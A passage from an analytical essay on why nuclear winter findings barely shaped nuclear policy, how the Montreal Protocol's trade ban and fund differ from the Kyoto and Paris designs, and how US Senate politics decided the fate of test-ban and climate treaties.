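The official record since then is thin. Scouras and colleagues conclude that nuclear winter has had very little effect, if any, on American strategy, and that no nuclear-armed state appears to have changed its war plans because of it. Warheads have become less powerful, which would limit the smoke, but Scouras and colleagues attribute this to other causes, such as better accuracy. American guidance published in 2013 rules out deliberately targeting civilians, but the stated reason is the law of war. Such a rule also protects the climate less than it might seem to, because many military and industrial targets are in or near cities, and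 a burning city produces the same smoke whatever the bomb was aimed at.

The main arms control treaties don't use the finding either. The 1987 intermediate-range missile treaty banned weapons based on how far they could fly. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and its successor New START limited the number of warheads, missiles and bombers. START's preamble says that nuclear war would have devastating consequences for all humanity, but people believed that long before 1983.

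### Would certainty have changed anything?

Officials have usually cited scientific uncertainty as their reason for not changing policy. Scouras and colleagues agree that uncertainty contributed, but doubt that it was the most important reason.

Weinberger's preface supports their doubt. He recalled earlier alarms about the worldwide effects of nuclear weapons and wrote that the government had concluded each time that the basic policy of deterrence would remain sound, even if the effect proved very widespread and very severe. He thought this was still true. By that reasoning, proof of nuclear winter would not have changed the basic policy.

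Uncertainty does not always prevent action. Governments limited CFCs on the basis of disputed models, and Weinberger himself was willing to rely on missile defences that did not yet exist. The uncertainty about nuclear winter has lasted partly because governments have spent little on reducing it. The Pentagon budgeted $1.5 million for research on the subject in 1985, and forty years later the National Academies still found that too little modelling had been done.

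### No one has seen a nuclear winter

Scientists could fly an aircraft into the ozone hole, but they can test nuclear winter only partially, by studying smoke from fires far smaller than hundreds of cities burning at once. The results have been mixed. When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Carl Sagan warned that the smoke might damage harvests in Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, which hurt the theory's reputation. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia did enter the stratosphere and kept rising as the sun warmed it, much as the theory predicts.

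No one has observed a nuclear winter, which helps explain why the scientific dispute has gone on so long, but it explains less well why policy has not changed. Photographs show what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where they killed up to 200,000 people by the end of 1945. That evidence has not led any of today's nuclear-armed states to give up its weapons.

### Weapons laboratories and universities

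Ross argues that institutional interests have shaped the science. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that nuclear war would probably disrupt the climate severely, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Sagan argued that even a successful first strike could ruin the country that launched it, because smoke from the enemy's cities would damage the attacker's harvests. Researchers now call this "self-assured destruction". If Sagan was right, a strategy that depends on being able to strike first loses much of its credibility, which threatens the interests of the laboratories that build weapons for it. Edward Teller, a physicist at Livermore and a strong supporter of American nuclear superiority, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued that nobody could know how much the climate would cool, though he did not deny that it might.

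Ross also complains that the weapons laboratories, which have far more money, do not work with the university researchers whose assumptions they criticise. If so, that is a good reason for the joint comparisons that the National Academies recommended. But the split between the two groups does not prove that the laboratories are wrong about the uncertainties. People with an interest in the answer can still be right, as Ross accepts, and the National Academies committee also found the uncertainties to be large. Sagan had policies to promote too. According to Scouras and colleagues, some government scientists resented the finding partly because they were responsible for understanding the effects of nuclear weapons and had missed this one. Scouras and colleagues themselves work at a laboratory that does research for the US military, yet they want nuclear strategy revised to take account of nuclear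 winter.

### What could one government do?

Scouras and colleagues give two main reasons why American strategists have neglected nuclear winter, and both would apply even to a government that fully believed the theory.

They call the first reason largely unspoken. If American leaders became convinced that a large nuclear war would starve their own country and Russian leaders did not, Russia might doubt that the United States would carry out its threat to retaliate, and could take more risks in a crisis. If leaders on both sides were convinced, both would be more cautious and neither would have an advantage. Each government therefore gains most by appearing unafraid of nuclear winter while its rival fears it, so we can infer little from official silence about what officials believe.

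The second reason is that no country can remove the danger alone. Even if the United States disarmed completely, Russia would still have enough warheads to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan proposed cutting the world's arsenals to a level too low to cause one, which Scouras and colleagues put at perhaps 500 to 2,000 warheads in total. That would mean cutting the 12,187 warheads that existed in January 2026 by 84% to 96%. Governments also have no substitute for nuclear deterrence. Scouras and colleagues considered other threats of retaliation, but judged cyber and chemical attacks not frightening enough and biological weapons largely uncontrollable. The 1963 test ban was much easier to accept because its signatories could continue testing underground.

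A government could reduce the risk of nuclear winter without deep cuts to its arsenal by using smaller warheads, avoiding targets near cities or exploding its weapons lower in the air, where the heat would ignite a smaller area. Weinberger discussed several such measures but put off a decision on them, in some cases for a good reason. A lower explosion, for example, can produce more fallout.

Governments could also store food and develop crops that tolerate cold and low light. Neither requires an agreement with an enemy or a new targeting plan, so deterrence does not explain very well why the United States made no such preparations in the 1980s. Scientific uncertainty explains it better, since the civil defence agency told Weinberger that changing its policies would be impractical until the science was more developed. Governments had no safe way to disarm alone, which seems to explain why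 nuclear winter did not lead to deep cuts in arsenals. Doubts about the science help explain why it did not lead even to cheap precautions.

### Did nuclear winter influence Gorbachev?

The best evidence that the finding did affect arms control comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1991. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, he said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. He could easily have heard about the finding, because his adviser Yevgeny Velikhov led a group of Soviet scientists who publicised it.

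Gorbachev was speaking more than a decade after the events, when he headed an environmental organisation, and he had other strong reasons to want arms control. Military spending was a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 had shown him what radioactive contamination could do. The 1987 treaty eliminated only a small share of the two countries' warheads, and a treaty designed to prevent a nuclear winter would have cut far more. Weinberger wrote in 1985 that the Soviet government had so far given no sign that it saw the issue as a reason to change its strategy. He dismissed Soviet research on the subject as propaganda based on borrowed American work, but he was not a neutral judge, and his report appeared in the month Gorbachev took office. The finding probably strengthened Gorbachev's wish to reduce nuclear weapons, but there is no good evidence that it determined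 what he agreed to.

### The ban treaty and the UN panel

Countries without nuclear weapons have made more use of the finding. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members. Ross calls the prospect of severe climatic disruption an important part of the reasoning behind it. At the treaty's first review conference, on 3 December 2026, a doctor speaking for IPPNW (2026) told delegates that the treaty existed because of the scientific evidence. That evidence included nuclear winter, along with burns, radiation sickness and the harm from nuclear tests. The treaty is the closest governments have come to a binding response to nuclear winter, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it has not reduced the number of weapons that could cause one.

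In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, including those on climate, farming and public health. It will be the first UN study of its kind since 1988. The resolution required no country to give up anything, but China was the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states to vote for it. France, Russia and Britain were the only countries to vote against it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war*, and the other five nuclear-armed states, including the United States, abstained. The vote is awkward for governments that cite uncertainty as their reason for inaction, because most of them declined to support a study meant to reduce it.

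According to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, the deputy chair told reporters that the panel's members hoped to influence nuclear-armed states "through the power of science". The panel met in Geneva in September 2026 and was still working in November, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). The UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says the panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027.

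### Arms control in late 2026

There are currently no arms control negotiations where the panel's findings could be considered, whatever it concludes. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing New START's main limits after the treaty expired, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). His administration wanted a new agreement that would include China, but by December it had not begun talks with either country.

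The presidents of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time on 19 November, during an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). President Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

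## What did the Montreal Protocol's design do that Kyoto's and Paris's did not?

The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading CFCs with countries that have not joined. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement have no such restriction, so a country can stay out, keep all its trade and still benefit from whatever cuts the members make. Montreal was therefore the only one of the three that penalized free riding. It is hard to say how much of its success this explains, because ozone was also an easier problem than climate change.

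### The rules side by side

| Rule | Montreal (1987, as amended) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | Emissions of six greenhouse gases | Nothing directly; each country sets its own target |
| Who must cut | All members, with later deadlines for developing countries | Industrialised countries | Every member must have a target but has no legal duty to meet it |
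| When it took effect | After 11 ratifications covering two thirds of world consumption (January 1989) | After 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide (February 2005) | After 55 ratifications covering 55% of world emissions (November 2016) |
| Trade with outsiders | No trade in the chemicals, and no imports of listed products containing them | No limits | No limits |
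| Money for poorer countries | A fund that pays their agreed extra costs | Credits for individual projects | A duty on rich countries to provide finance, with no amount in the treaty |
| How targets tighten | A two-thirds vote can bind every member | New targets bind only countries that ratify them | Each country makes a new pledge every five years |
| After a breach | Review by a committee, with funding and trade as leverage | The excess plus 30% comes off the next period's limit | Review by experts who cannot impose penalties |

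The Montreal Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a member can't meet its limit by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals. The original text, which the British government printed as HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), also barred members from subtracting exports to non-members, starting in 1993. A member that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 was then counted as consuming 70 tonnes if the buyer was a member and 100 if it was not, so sales to non-members used up the seller's own allowance.

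The amended treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, gives countries little to gain from waiting to join. Countries that join late must immediately meet the limits that already apply to founding members, apart from the concessions for developing countries. A member that rejects a later amendment is treated as a non-member for the chemicals it covers, so the threat of trade restrictions returns each time the list grows. For chemicals already on the list, two thirds of the members voting can bring deadlines forward for everyone, provided that majorities of both developing and other countries agree.

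### Three tests for a treaty

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must attract nearly all countries (participation), get them to keep their promises (compliance) and require large cuts (depth). It has to do all three together, because an attempt to fix one often weakens another. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan worried that industry would move to the US to avoid the limits. They agreed to join only in return for generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and soils, so Kyoto gained members but required smaller cuts.

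To assess compliance, Barrett compared each country's Kyoto limit for 2008–2012 with its emissions in 2005. The figures exclude forests and other land use.

| Country | Kyoto limit, relative to base year (usually 1990) | Emissions in 2005, relative to base year | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +15% | +53.3% | 38.3 over |
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% | 31.3 over |
| United States (did not ratify) | −7% | +16.3% | 23.3 over |
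| Japan | −6% | +6.9% | 12.9 over |
| Germany | −21% | −18.4% | 2.6 over |
| Britain | −12.5% | −14.8% | 2.3 under |
| Russia | 0% | −28.7% | 28.7 under |
| Ukraine | 0% | −54.7% | 54.7 under |

Russia and Ukraine emitted far less than their Kyoto limits allowed because their economies had collapsed after 1990. They could sell the unused allowance, which critics called "hot air", to countries over their limits. A buyer could then comply without anyone's emissions falling.

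The gaps did not reliably predict which countries would break the rules. Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving Kyoto. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, found that all 36 countries that fully participated had complied, nine of them with the help of purchased permits or credits. Formal compliance was therefore much better than Barrett had feared. But Kyoto still failed on participation and depth, because developing countries had no limits and the required cuts averaged only about 5%. Barrett points out that global emissions would have kept rising even if every country had joined and complied.

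Canada's exit also shows how weak the penalty was. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand one generous enough to offset the penalty, or refuse to take part. Other members could also suspend an offending country's right to trade emissions permits. Barrett doubted they would, because removing a large seller would raise the price for every buyer.

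### How a trade ban changes the decision to join

Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to join a treaty and cut a pollutant. Each country's cut costs it 5 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit. A country is therefore 4 units worse off if it joins than if it stays out, whatever the others do, so none joins. Yet if all ten made the cut, each would receive 10 units in benefits at a cost of 5, for a net gain of 5.

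Now suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.8 for each member it can't trade with. If six other countries have joined, it loses 4.8 by staying out, which is more than the 4 it would lose by joining.

| Other countries already in | Result of joining | Result of staying out, no trade ban | Result of staying out, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0.6 |
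| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |

The trade ban makes full membership stable, but it doesn't get the treaty started, because the first few countries to join would still lose. A minimum participation clause can solve this. If the treaty takes effect only once seven countries have ratified it, none of them risks paying for a cut in a group that is too small. With six partners, each of the seven has no reason to leave, and the other three do better by joining. Kyoto and Paris also had such clauses, but without a trade ban, nothing pushed the remaining countries to join.

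This example ignores what members lose by banning trade with outsiders. If those losses were large, members might drop the ban, and outsiders would expect them to. Barrett argues that Montreal's threat was believable because the ban also protected its members. Without the ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

Members could instead threaten to stop cutting emissions if anyone leaves. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1997) shows why this threat fails in large groups. With the same numbers, six members each gain 1. If one left, the other five would gain nothing by carrying on, so they might as well stop, and the threat is believable. But if one of ten members left, the other nine would carry on because they would still gain 4 each, and the country that left would get 9 instead of 5. A treaty that relies on this threat can therefore keep only six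 members.

If each cut were worth 2 instead of 1, the treaty could keep only three members, because even a small group would gain by continuing its cuts after a member left. But full cooperation would be worth 15 to each country instead of 5. A treaty that relies on the threat to resume polluting therefore works least well when countries have the most to gain from cooperating. A trade ban avoids this problem because members can punish an outsider without polluting again themselves.

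### What if countries knew where the danger began?

Fear of a disaster might replace trade penalties if everyone knew how much pollution would trigger it. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes an experiment in which Milinski and colleagues gave €40 to each student in groups of six. Over ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot without talking to the others. If the pot reached €120, the students kept the money they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing that money. Only five of ten groups reached the target.

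Barrett thinks a treaty would have saved the other five. If all six agree to pay €20 each and one drops out, the remaining five can lower their total payment to €84, leaving the outsider to pay the last €36. The outsider keeps €4 if it pays, and if it refuses, it has a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is also worth €4 on average. Either choice is worth less than the €20 it would have kept inside the treaty, so it has no reason to leave.

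Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested a related prediction in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), this time letting players propose targets and make pledges. Players in groups of ten contributed poker chips to avoid a shared loss. Some groups knew that the threshold for avoiding it was 150 chips, while others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, even when the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain.

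When players know the threshold, one who holds back can make everyone lose, themselves included, but when it could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which may not be worth what it costs the player. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that groups often succeeded once it was small enough. Climate scientists can't yet locate dangerous thresholds that precisely, and the experiments suggest that a roughly known limit, such as 2°C of warming, will not make countries act. However, the games leave out much of real diplomacy, including elections, lobbying and large differences in wealth.

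Montreal's negotiators had no agreed danger threshold either, so the treaty could not rely on this kind of self-interest.

### Money and pressure

The 1987 treaty offered developing countries technical help and ten extra years to comply, but it set up no fund. In *Enforcing International Law* (2000), Victor writes that a group of countries led by India refused to strengthen the treaty in 1990 until it included one. Governments then created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the agreed extra costs of compliance. If a refrigerator factory needs $2 million of new equipment anyway and the ozone-safe version costs $3 million, the fund pays the $1 million difference. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Victor thinks few developing countries would have joined without the fund.

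India had planned to produce and use more CFCs. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it joined in 1992 because its potential export market was shrinking and the fund promised to help with its costs. Barrett writes that members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. India's case makes this doubtful, since the treaty's ban on importing CFCs from non-members began in 1990, two years before India joined. The fund and the ban came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

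The treaty's formal procedure for handling breaches was weak. Governments designed it after agreeing on most of the limits, and those that feared strong enforcement accepted only a mild version. By late 1994 it was clear that Russia, Ukraine and Belarus would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production and use. Russia would not supply data either. As a former superpower it did not count as a developing country, so the Multilateral Fund could not pay it. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, offered to cover much of the cost if Russia cooperated with the treaty's review committee, and Western governments unofficially threatened sanctions. Russia then supplied the data and a plan. Victor concludes that in hard cases the committee succeeded only when it could use money and threats from outside the procedure.

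A more serious breach came to light in 2018. Members had reported almost no production since 2010 of CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam. But in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka and colleagues (2018) found that the chemical's concentration in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and suspected secret production.

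The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then reported that Chinese foam manufacturers had admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China inspected foam factories and shut down illegal production. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, returning to their 2008–2012 average.

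Scientists outside the treaty's reporting system discovered the breach, which government reports had missed. They could do so because CFC-11 has no natural source and is detectable in the air. Members did not impose trade sanctions on China. Publicity and diplomatic pressure seem to have been enough, though China had also long received money from the fund and had a large legal trade in refrigerants to protect.

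### Do treaties with enforcement work better?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) provides the most systematic evidence. It reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many fields and combined the results of the 82 with the best methods. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments wanted. Among treaties on other subjects, including the environment, human rights and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to improve results.

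This is consistent with Barrett's theory but doesn't prove it, because governments do not choose enforcement rules at random. If they accept strong penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, as Victor's account suggests, the penalties will seem to cause compliance that would have happened anyway. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and underestimate penalties. Victor argues that countries comply with most environmental treaties because those treaties require little, so a high compliance rate may not show whether enforcement matters.

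### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

Barrett himself calls the starting conditions for ozone "unusually favourable". Ozone loss threatened every country, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements. If these conditions fully explain Montreal's success, countries would have done what its rules required even without them.

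That is more plausible for the United States than for India, which changed course only after the treaty changed what India would gain and lose. In industrialised countries, too, research on substitutes accelerated only after governments had signed. Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the EPA, told Inside Climate News that "it was almost a joke" how few alternatives companies had disclosed at a meeting in Montreal before the signing.

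HFC-23 allows a closer comparison because both Montreal and Kyoto have applied to it. This strong greenhouse gas is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under Kyoto, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell them to companies in rich countries. An analysis by Michael Wara, which Barrett cites, found that some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. Wara estimated that governments could have eliminated these emissions for under €100 million, saving €4.6 billion in credits. In 2016, governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment, which requires members that make these refrigerants to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. The gas and the factories were the same under both treaties, so the difference in cost came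 from the rules.

By January 2026, 172 countries had joined the Kigali Amendment. Its ban on trading HFCs with non-members does not begin until 2033, so these countries joined either because they expected the ban or because phasing down HFCs was fairly cheap. The design also has limits. American growers, for example, long had exemptions that let them keep using methyl bromide.

A similar trade ban would be much harder to apply to carbon dioxide. Montreal's list of products containing CFCs has only six categories, including refrigerators, aerosols and fire extinguishers. Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but experts judged this unworkable. A carbon ban would need that kind of rule, because the emissions come from making a product and do not remain in it. Two identical steel bars can have very different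 emissions if one was made using coal power and the other using hydropower.

Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. Such a charge stops foreign producers from gaining an advantage by polluting, but Barrett points out that it does not remove countries' temptation to free ride. A penalty harsh enough to do that might start a trade war, and poorer countries might reasonably see it as unfair.

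### Was Paris the only deal available?

Defenders of Paris argue that governments had already tried binding targets at Kyoto and could not get the largest emitters to accept them. Letting each country choose its own target brought China, India and the United States into one agreement, though the United States has since left.

Nathaniel Keohane, who heads a climate research group, told Inside Climate News that he saw good signs Paris was beginning to work as intended. In his view, countries would set targets, report their progress in public and feel pressure to meet them. *Paris climate agreement walkthrough* (2015) summarises Article 15 as providing for a committee of experts to "promote compliance", but the committee cannot punish anyone.

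Barrett and Dannenberg tested this kind of pressure shortly before the Paris conference. In another game with an uncertain threshold, players set a common goal, made pledges and reviewed one another's pledges. Review led players to set higher goals and pledge more, but they contributed barely more than players whose pledges were not reviewed. Governments care about their reputations for longer than players in a short game do, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of review. But its result resembles what has happened since 2015, as pledges have become more ambitious while global emissions have continued to rise.

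Jessica Green, a political scientist, thinks Barrett focuses on the wrong problem. She sees the fossil fuel industry's influence on governments as the main obstacle, and thinks no treaty can achieve more than small gains until that changes. This would explain why governments did not agree to trade penalties. It is a less convincing reason to think penalties would make no difference, because the Montreal Protocol changed what companies expected and therefore what they wanted.

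Montreal and Paris also differ in the consequences of leaving. A country can leave either treaty with a year's notice after an initial period of a few years. A country that leaves Montreal can no longer trade the controlled chemicals with members, and no country has ever left. The United States has left Paris twice without any penalty under the treaty.

Barrett would keep Paris, which he says "is not enough", and add smaller agreements, each covering one gas or industry and using whatever form of enforcement suits it. His model is the Kigali Amendment, which governments adopted ten months after Paris, with binding limits and a future trade ban. Paris may well have been the only deal available for all greenhouse gases together, but the same governments accepted much stricter rules for one group of gases.

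## Why did the United States Senate approve some of these treaties and not others?

The United States joined the Kigali Amendment with the Senate's consent and the Paris Agreement without it. Under the Constitution, a president may ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. This rule lets more than a third of those senators block a treaty, and it has influenced what American negotiators ask for and how presidents try to avoid a vote.

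### What the two-thirds rule demands

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat it. A president whose party holds 55 seats needs at least 12 votes from outside the party, even if all 55 of its senators vote for the treaty.

Opponents can also stop a treaty without voting it down. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act on one. A treaty that the committee ignores stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next.

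| Measure | Date of vote | For and against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 24 September 1963 | 80–19 | 66 |
| Montreal Protocol | 14 March 1988 | 83–0 | 56 |
| Framework climate convention | 7 October 1992 | No roll call | Two thirds of those present |
| Byrd-Hagel resolution, before Kyoto | 25 July 1997 | 95–0 | Simple majority |
| Comprehensive test ban | 13 October 1999 | 48–51, with one senator answering "present" | 67 |
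| Kigali Amendment | 21 September 2022 | 69–27 | 64 |

The table understates how often treaties fail, because presidents seldom force a vote they expect to lose. Kyoto is missing for that reason.

### What the military was promised in 1963

The 1963 test ban would have failed if 15 of the senators who voted for it had voted against it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were best placed to change those senators' minds. Earlier that year they had told Defence Secretary McNamara that a ban covering underground tests would not be in the national interest, because the Soviet Union could cheat with explosions too small to detect. They accepted the narrower treaty, which still allowed underground tests, on four conditions known as safeguards. The government would run an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume tests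 in the atmosphere and improve its ability to detect foreign tests.

The Senate leaders of both parties then asked the president to put such promises in writing. Kennedy (1963) gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*. They covered the chiefs' four points and several political worries. For example, he promised that the treaty would not limit the use of nuclear weapons in war or amount to recognition of East Germany.

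Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader and one of the two recipients, supported the treaty, as did most Republican senators, according to the Council for Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009). The day before the final vote, John Tower of Texas proposed delaying the treaty until it provided for on-site inspections. Voteview's database of congressional votes records that his proposal lost 16 to 76 (*88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*). Few senators insisted on inspections for tests that the United States could detect from abroad.

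The safeguards addressed the military's main objection, but they also committed the government to the underground testing that many supporters of a ban had hoped to end. Nobody knows how many votes the safeguards won.

### Two easy votes

The Montreal Protocol needed no such bargain in the Senate. By March 1988, DuPont and the industry's main lobby had accepted international controls, and a Republican administration had submitted the treaty with the agreement of every key agency. The EPA could carry it out under existing law. The Senate voted a day before the international panel announced that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere, so that announcement can't explain the result.

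Senators approved the 1992 climate convention just as readily, without recording individual votes. The convention set a general aim for rich countries but no binding limit on their emissions, because the administration of George H. W. Bush had refused to accept one. The Foreign Relations Committee said that any later agreement on binding targets would have to come back to the Senate. Senators therefore supported negotiating about climate change without having to decide whether to accept the cost of cutting emissions.

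### Did the exemption for developing countries sink Kyoto?

In July 1997, as negotiators prepared for Kyoto, the Senate adopted a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It urged President Clinton not to sign an agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. It also opposed any limits on American emissions unless developing countries took on new commitments "within the same compliance period".

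The resolution had no legal force, and its 95 supporters included John Kerry, who favoured a climate treaty, as well as senators who opposed one. But the vote showed Clinton that he was far short of the 67 votes he needed for the kind of treaty then under negotiation. Kyoto set no limits for developing countries. Clinton's government signed it in 1998, but Vice President Gore said the administration would not send it to the Senate without meaningful participation by those countries. Sunstein notes that Congress also barred the EPA from spending money to put Kyoto into effect.

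The exemption can't fully explain Kyoto's failure, because no senator voted against Montreal, which gave developing countries a ten-year delay and let them increase their use of CFCs up to a set level in the meantime. Sunstein points out that Montreal therefore contained no commitments of the kind the Byrd-Hagel resolution demanded.

The Montreal Protocol only postponed cuts for developing countries, while the Kyoto Protocol left any limits for them to later negotiations. Montreal's trade ban also made it harder for producers to escape the rules by moving.

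The larger difference was probably cost. If a rule adds $1 to the cost of a $500 refrigerator made in the United States, an exempt foreign competitor gains very little. If limits on energy use add $50, the same exemption could determine where companies build their factories. Senators therefore had much more reason to worry about China's exemption from Kyoto than about its ten-year delay on CFCs. On the estimates Sunstein uses, Kyoto would also have cost the United States far more than it was worth to the country, so ending the exemption might not have won 67 votes.

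### The same safeguards, without underground tests

Four Republican senators voted for the comprehensive test ban in 1999. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee hearings concerned senators' doubts about whether the United States could detect cheating and whether it could keep its weapons safe and reliable without exploding any.

Clinton had tried to answer both with six safeguards modelled on those of 1963. They included a research programme to maintain the weapons without tests and a promise to consider leaving the treaty if that programme failed. The defence secretary, William Cohen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Henry Shelton, told senators that the safeguards were sufficient. The Senate still rejected the treaty, so military support did not guarantee approval.

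Clinton could not offer the first of the 1963 safeguards, continued underground testing, because the new treaty banned it. Senators instead had to trust computer models and experiments that had been in development for only a few years.

Procedure also hurt the treaty. The Republican leadership held it in committee for two years and then scheduled a vote with about two weeks' notice. When it was clear the treaty would lose, 62 senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few opponents insisted on going ahead. With more time, supporters might have avoided a formal defeat, but they were less likely to have found the 19 extra votes they needed. The treaty is still with the Foreign Relations Committee.

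### A climate treaty that passed

The Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs, is effectively a climate treaty, since HFCs do almost no harm to ozone. It also gives developing countries more time than rich countries, which must cut their production and use of HFCs by 85% by 2036. Some developing countries have until 2047. Yet more than 20 Republican senators voted for the amendment in 2022.

The Kigali Amendment had advantages that Kyoto lacked. Congress had already passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, or AIM Act, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Stratospheric Ozone Treaties and the Kigali Amendment* (2022) shows that the law lists the same 18 chemicals as the treaty and ends at the same 85% cut. American companies would have to make the cuts whether or not the Senate approved the treaty, so rejecting it would have saved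 them little. Rejection would also have cost them sales once the treaty's trade ban began in 2033.

Manufacturers had also invested in the replacements. The US Chamber of Commerce supported ratification, according to NRDC's *Senate Ratifies Amendment to Global Treaty Phasing-Down Super-pollutant HFCs*, a statement from an environmental group that wanted the treaty. The IIR's *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment* repeats an industry estimate that joining would support 33,000 new manufacturing jobs and bring $12.5 billion in investment. Senators could cite these figures to voters, although the companies that produced them stood to benefit, and it is unclear how many of the jobs depended on the treaty, since the phase-down was already law.

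Senators again objected to the treaty's easier terms for developing countries. This time they attached a statement that China should no longer count as a developing country under the treaty and called on the government to seek that change. The Senate then approved the treaty, even though China kept its easier terms. Together with the 1988 vote, this suggests that the Senate rejects a treaty over unequal obligations only when its costs are already hard to accept.

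Even so, Kigali would have failed if six senators had changed sides, and more than half of the Republicans voted no, as Rogers and Barrett reported in *Senate approves treaty to combat climate crisis*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued against the treaty in *The Kigali Amendment Offers Little Benefit to the Climate*, objecting that it would raise the price of cooling and barely affect the climate. Industry support could help win votes, but it could not make a president submit the treaty to the Senate. Republican senators had asked Trump to do so during his first term and he never did, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022).

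### Joining Paris without the Senate

President Obama had no realistic chance of finding the 67 Senate votes, a two-thirds majority, that a new climate treaty would need, so he joined the Paris Agreement through an executive agreement, which a president can make without submitting it to the Senate. To make this legally defensible, American negotiators had to keep new binding targets out of the text. On the last day of the Paris conference, they refused to accept a sentence saying that rich countries "shall" cut their emissions until "shall" was changed to "should".

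Joining the Paris Agreement by executive action also made it easy to leave, because a later president could withdraw alone. The first American absence lasted only 107 days, from 4 November 2020 to 19 February 2021, according to dates from a UN spokesman in the 21st Century Chronicle. It was short largely because the agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years. That restriction had expired by January 2025, when Trump gave notice again, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026.

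Senate approval did not guarantee that American membership would last, since Trump is also withdrawing the United States from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved. His administration announced the decision on 7 January 2026, and the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026) records formal withdrawal on 27 February 2026. The United States is still a member in December 2026, but its membership will end on 27 February 2027 unless it changes course.

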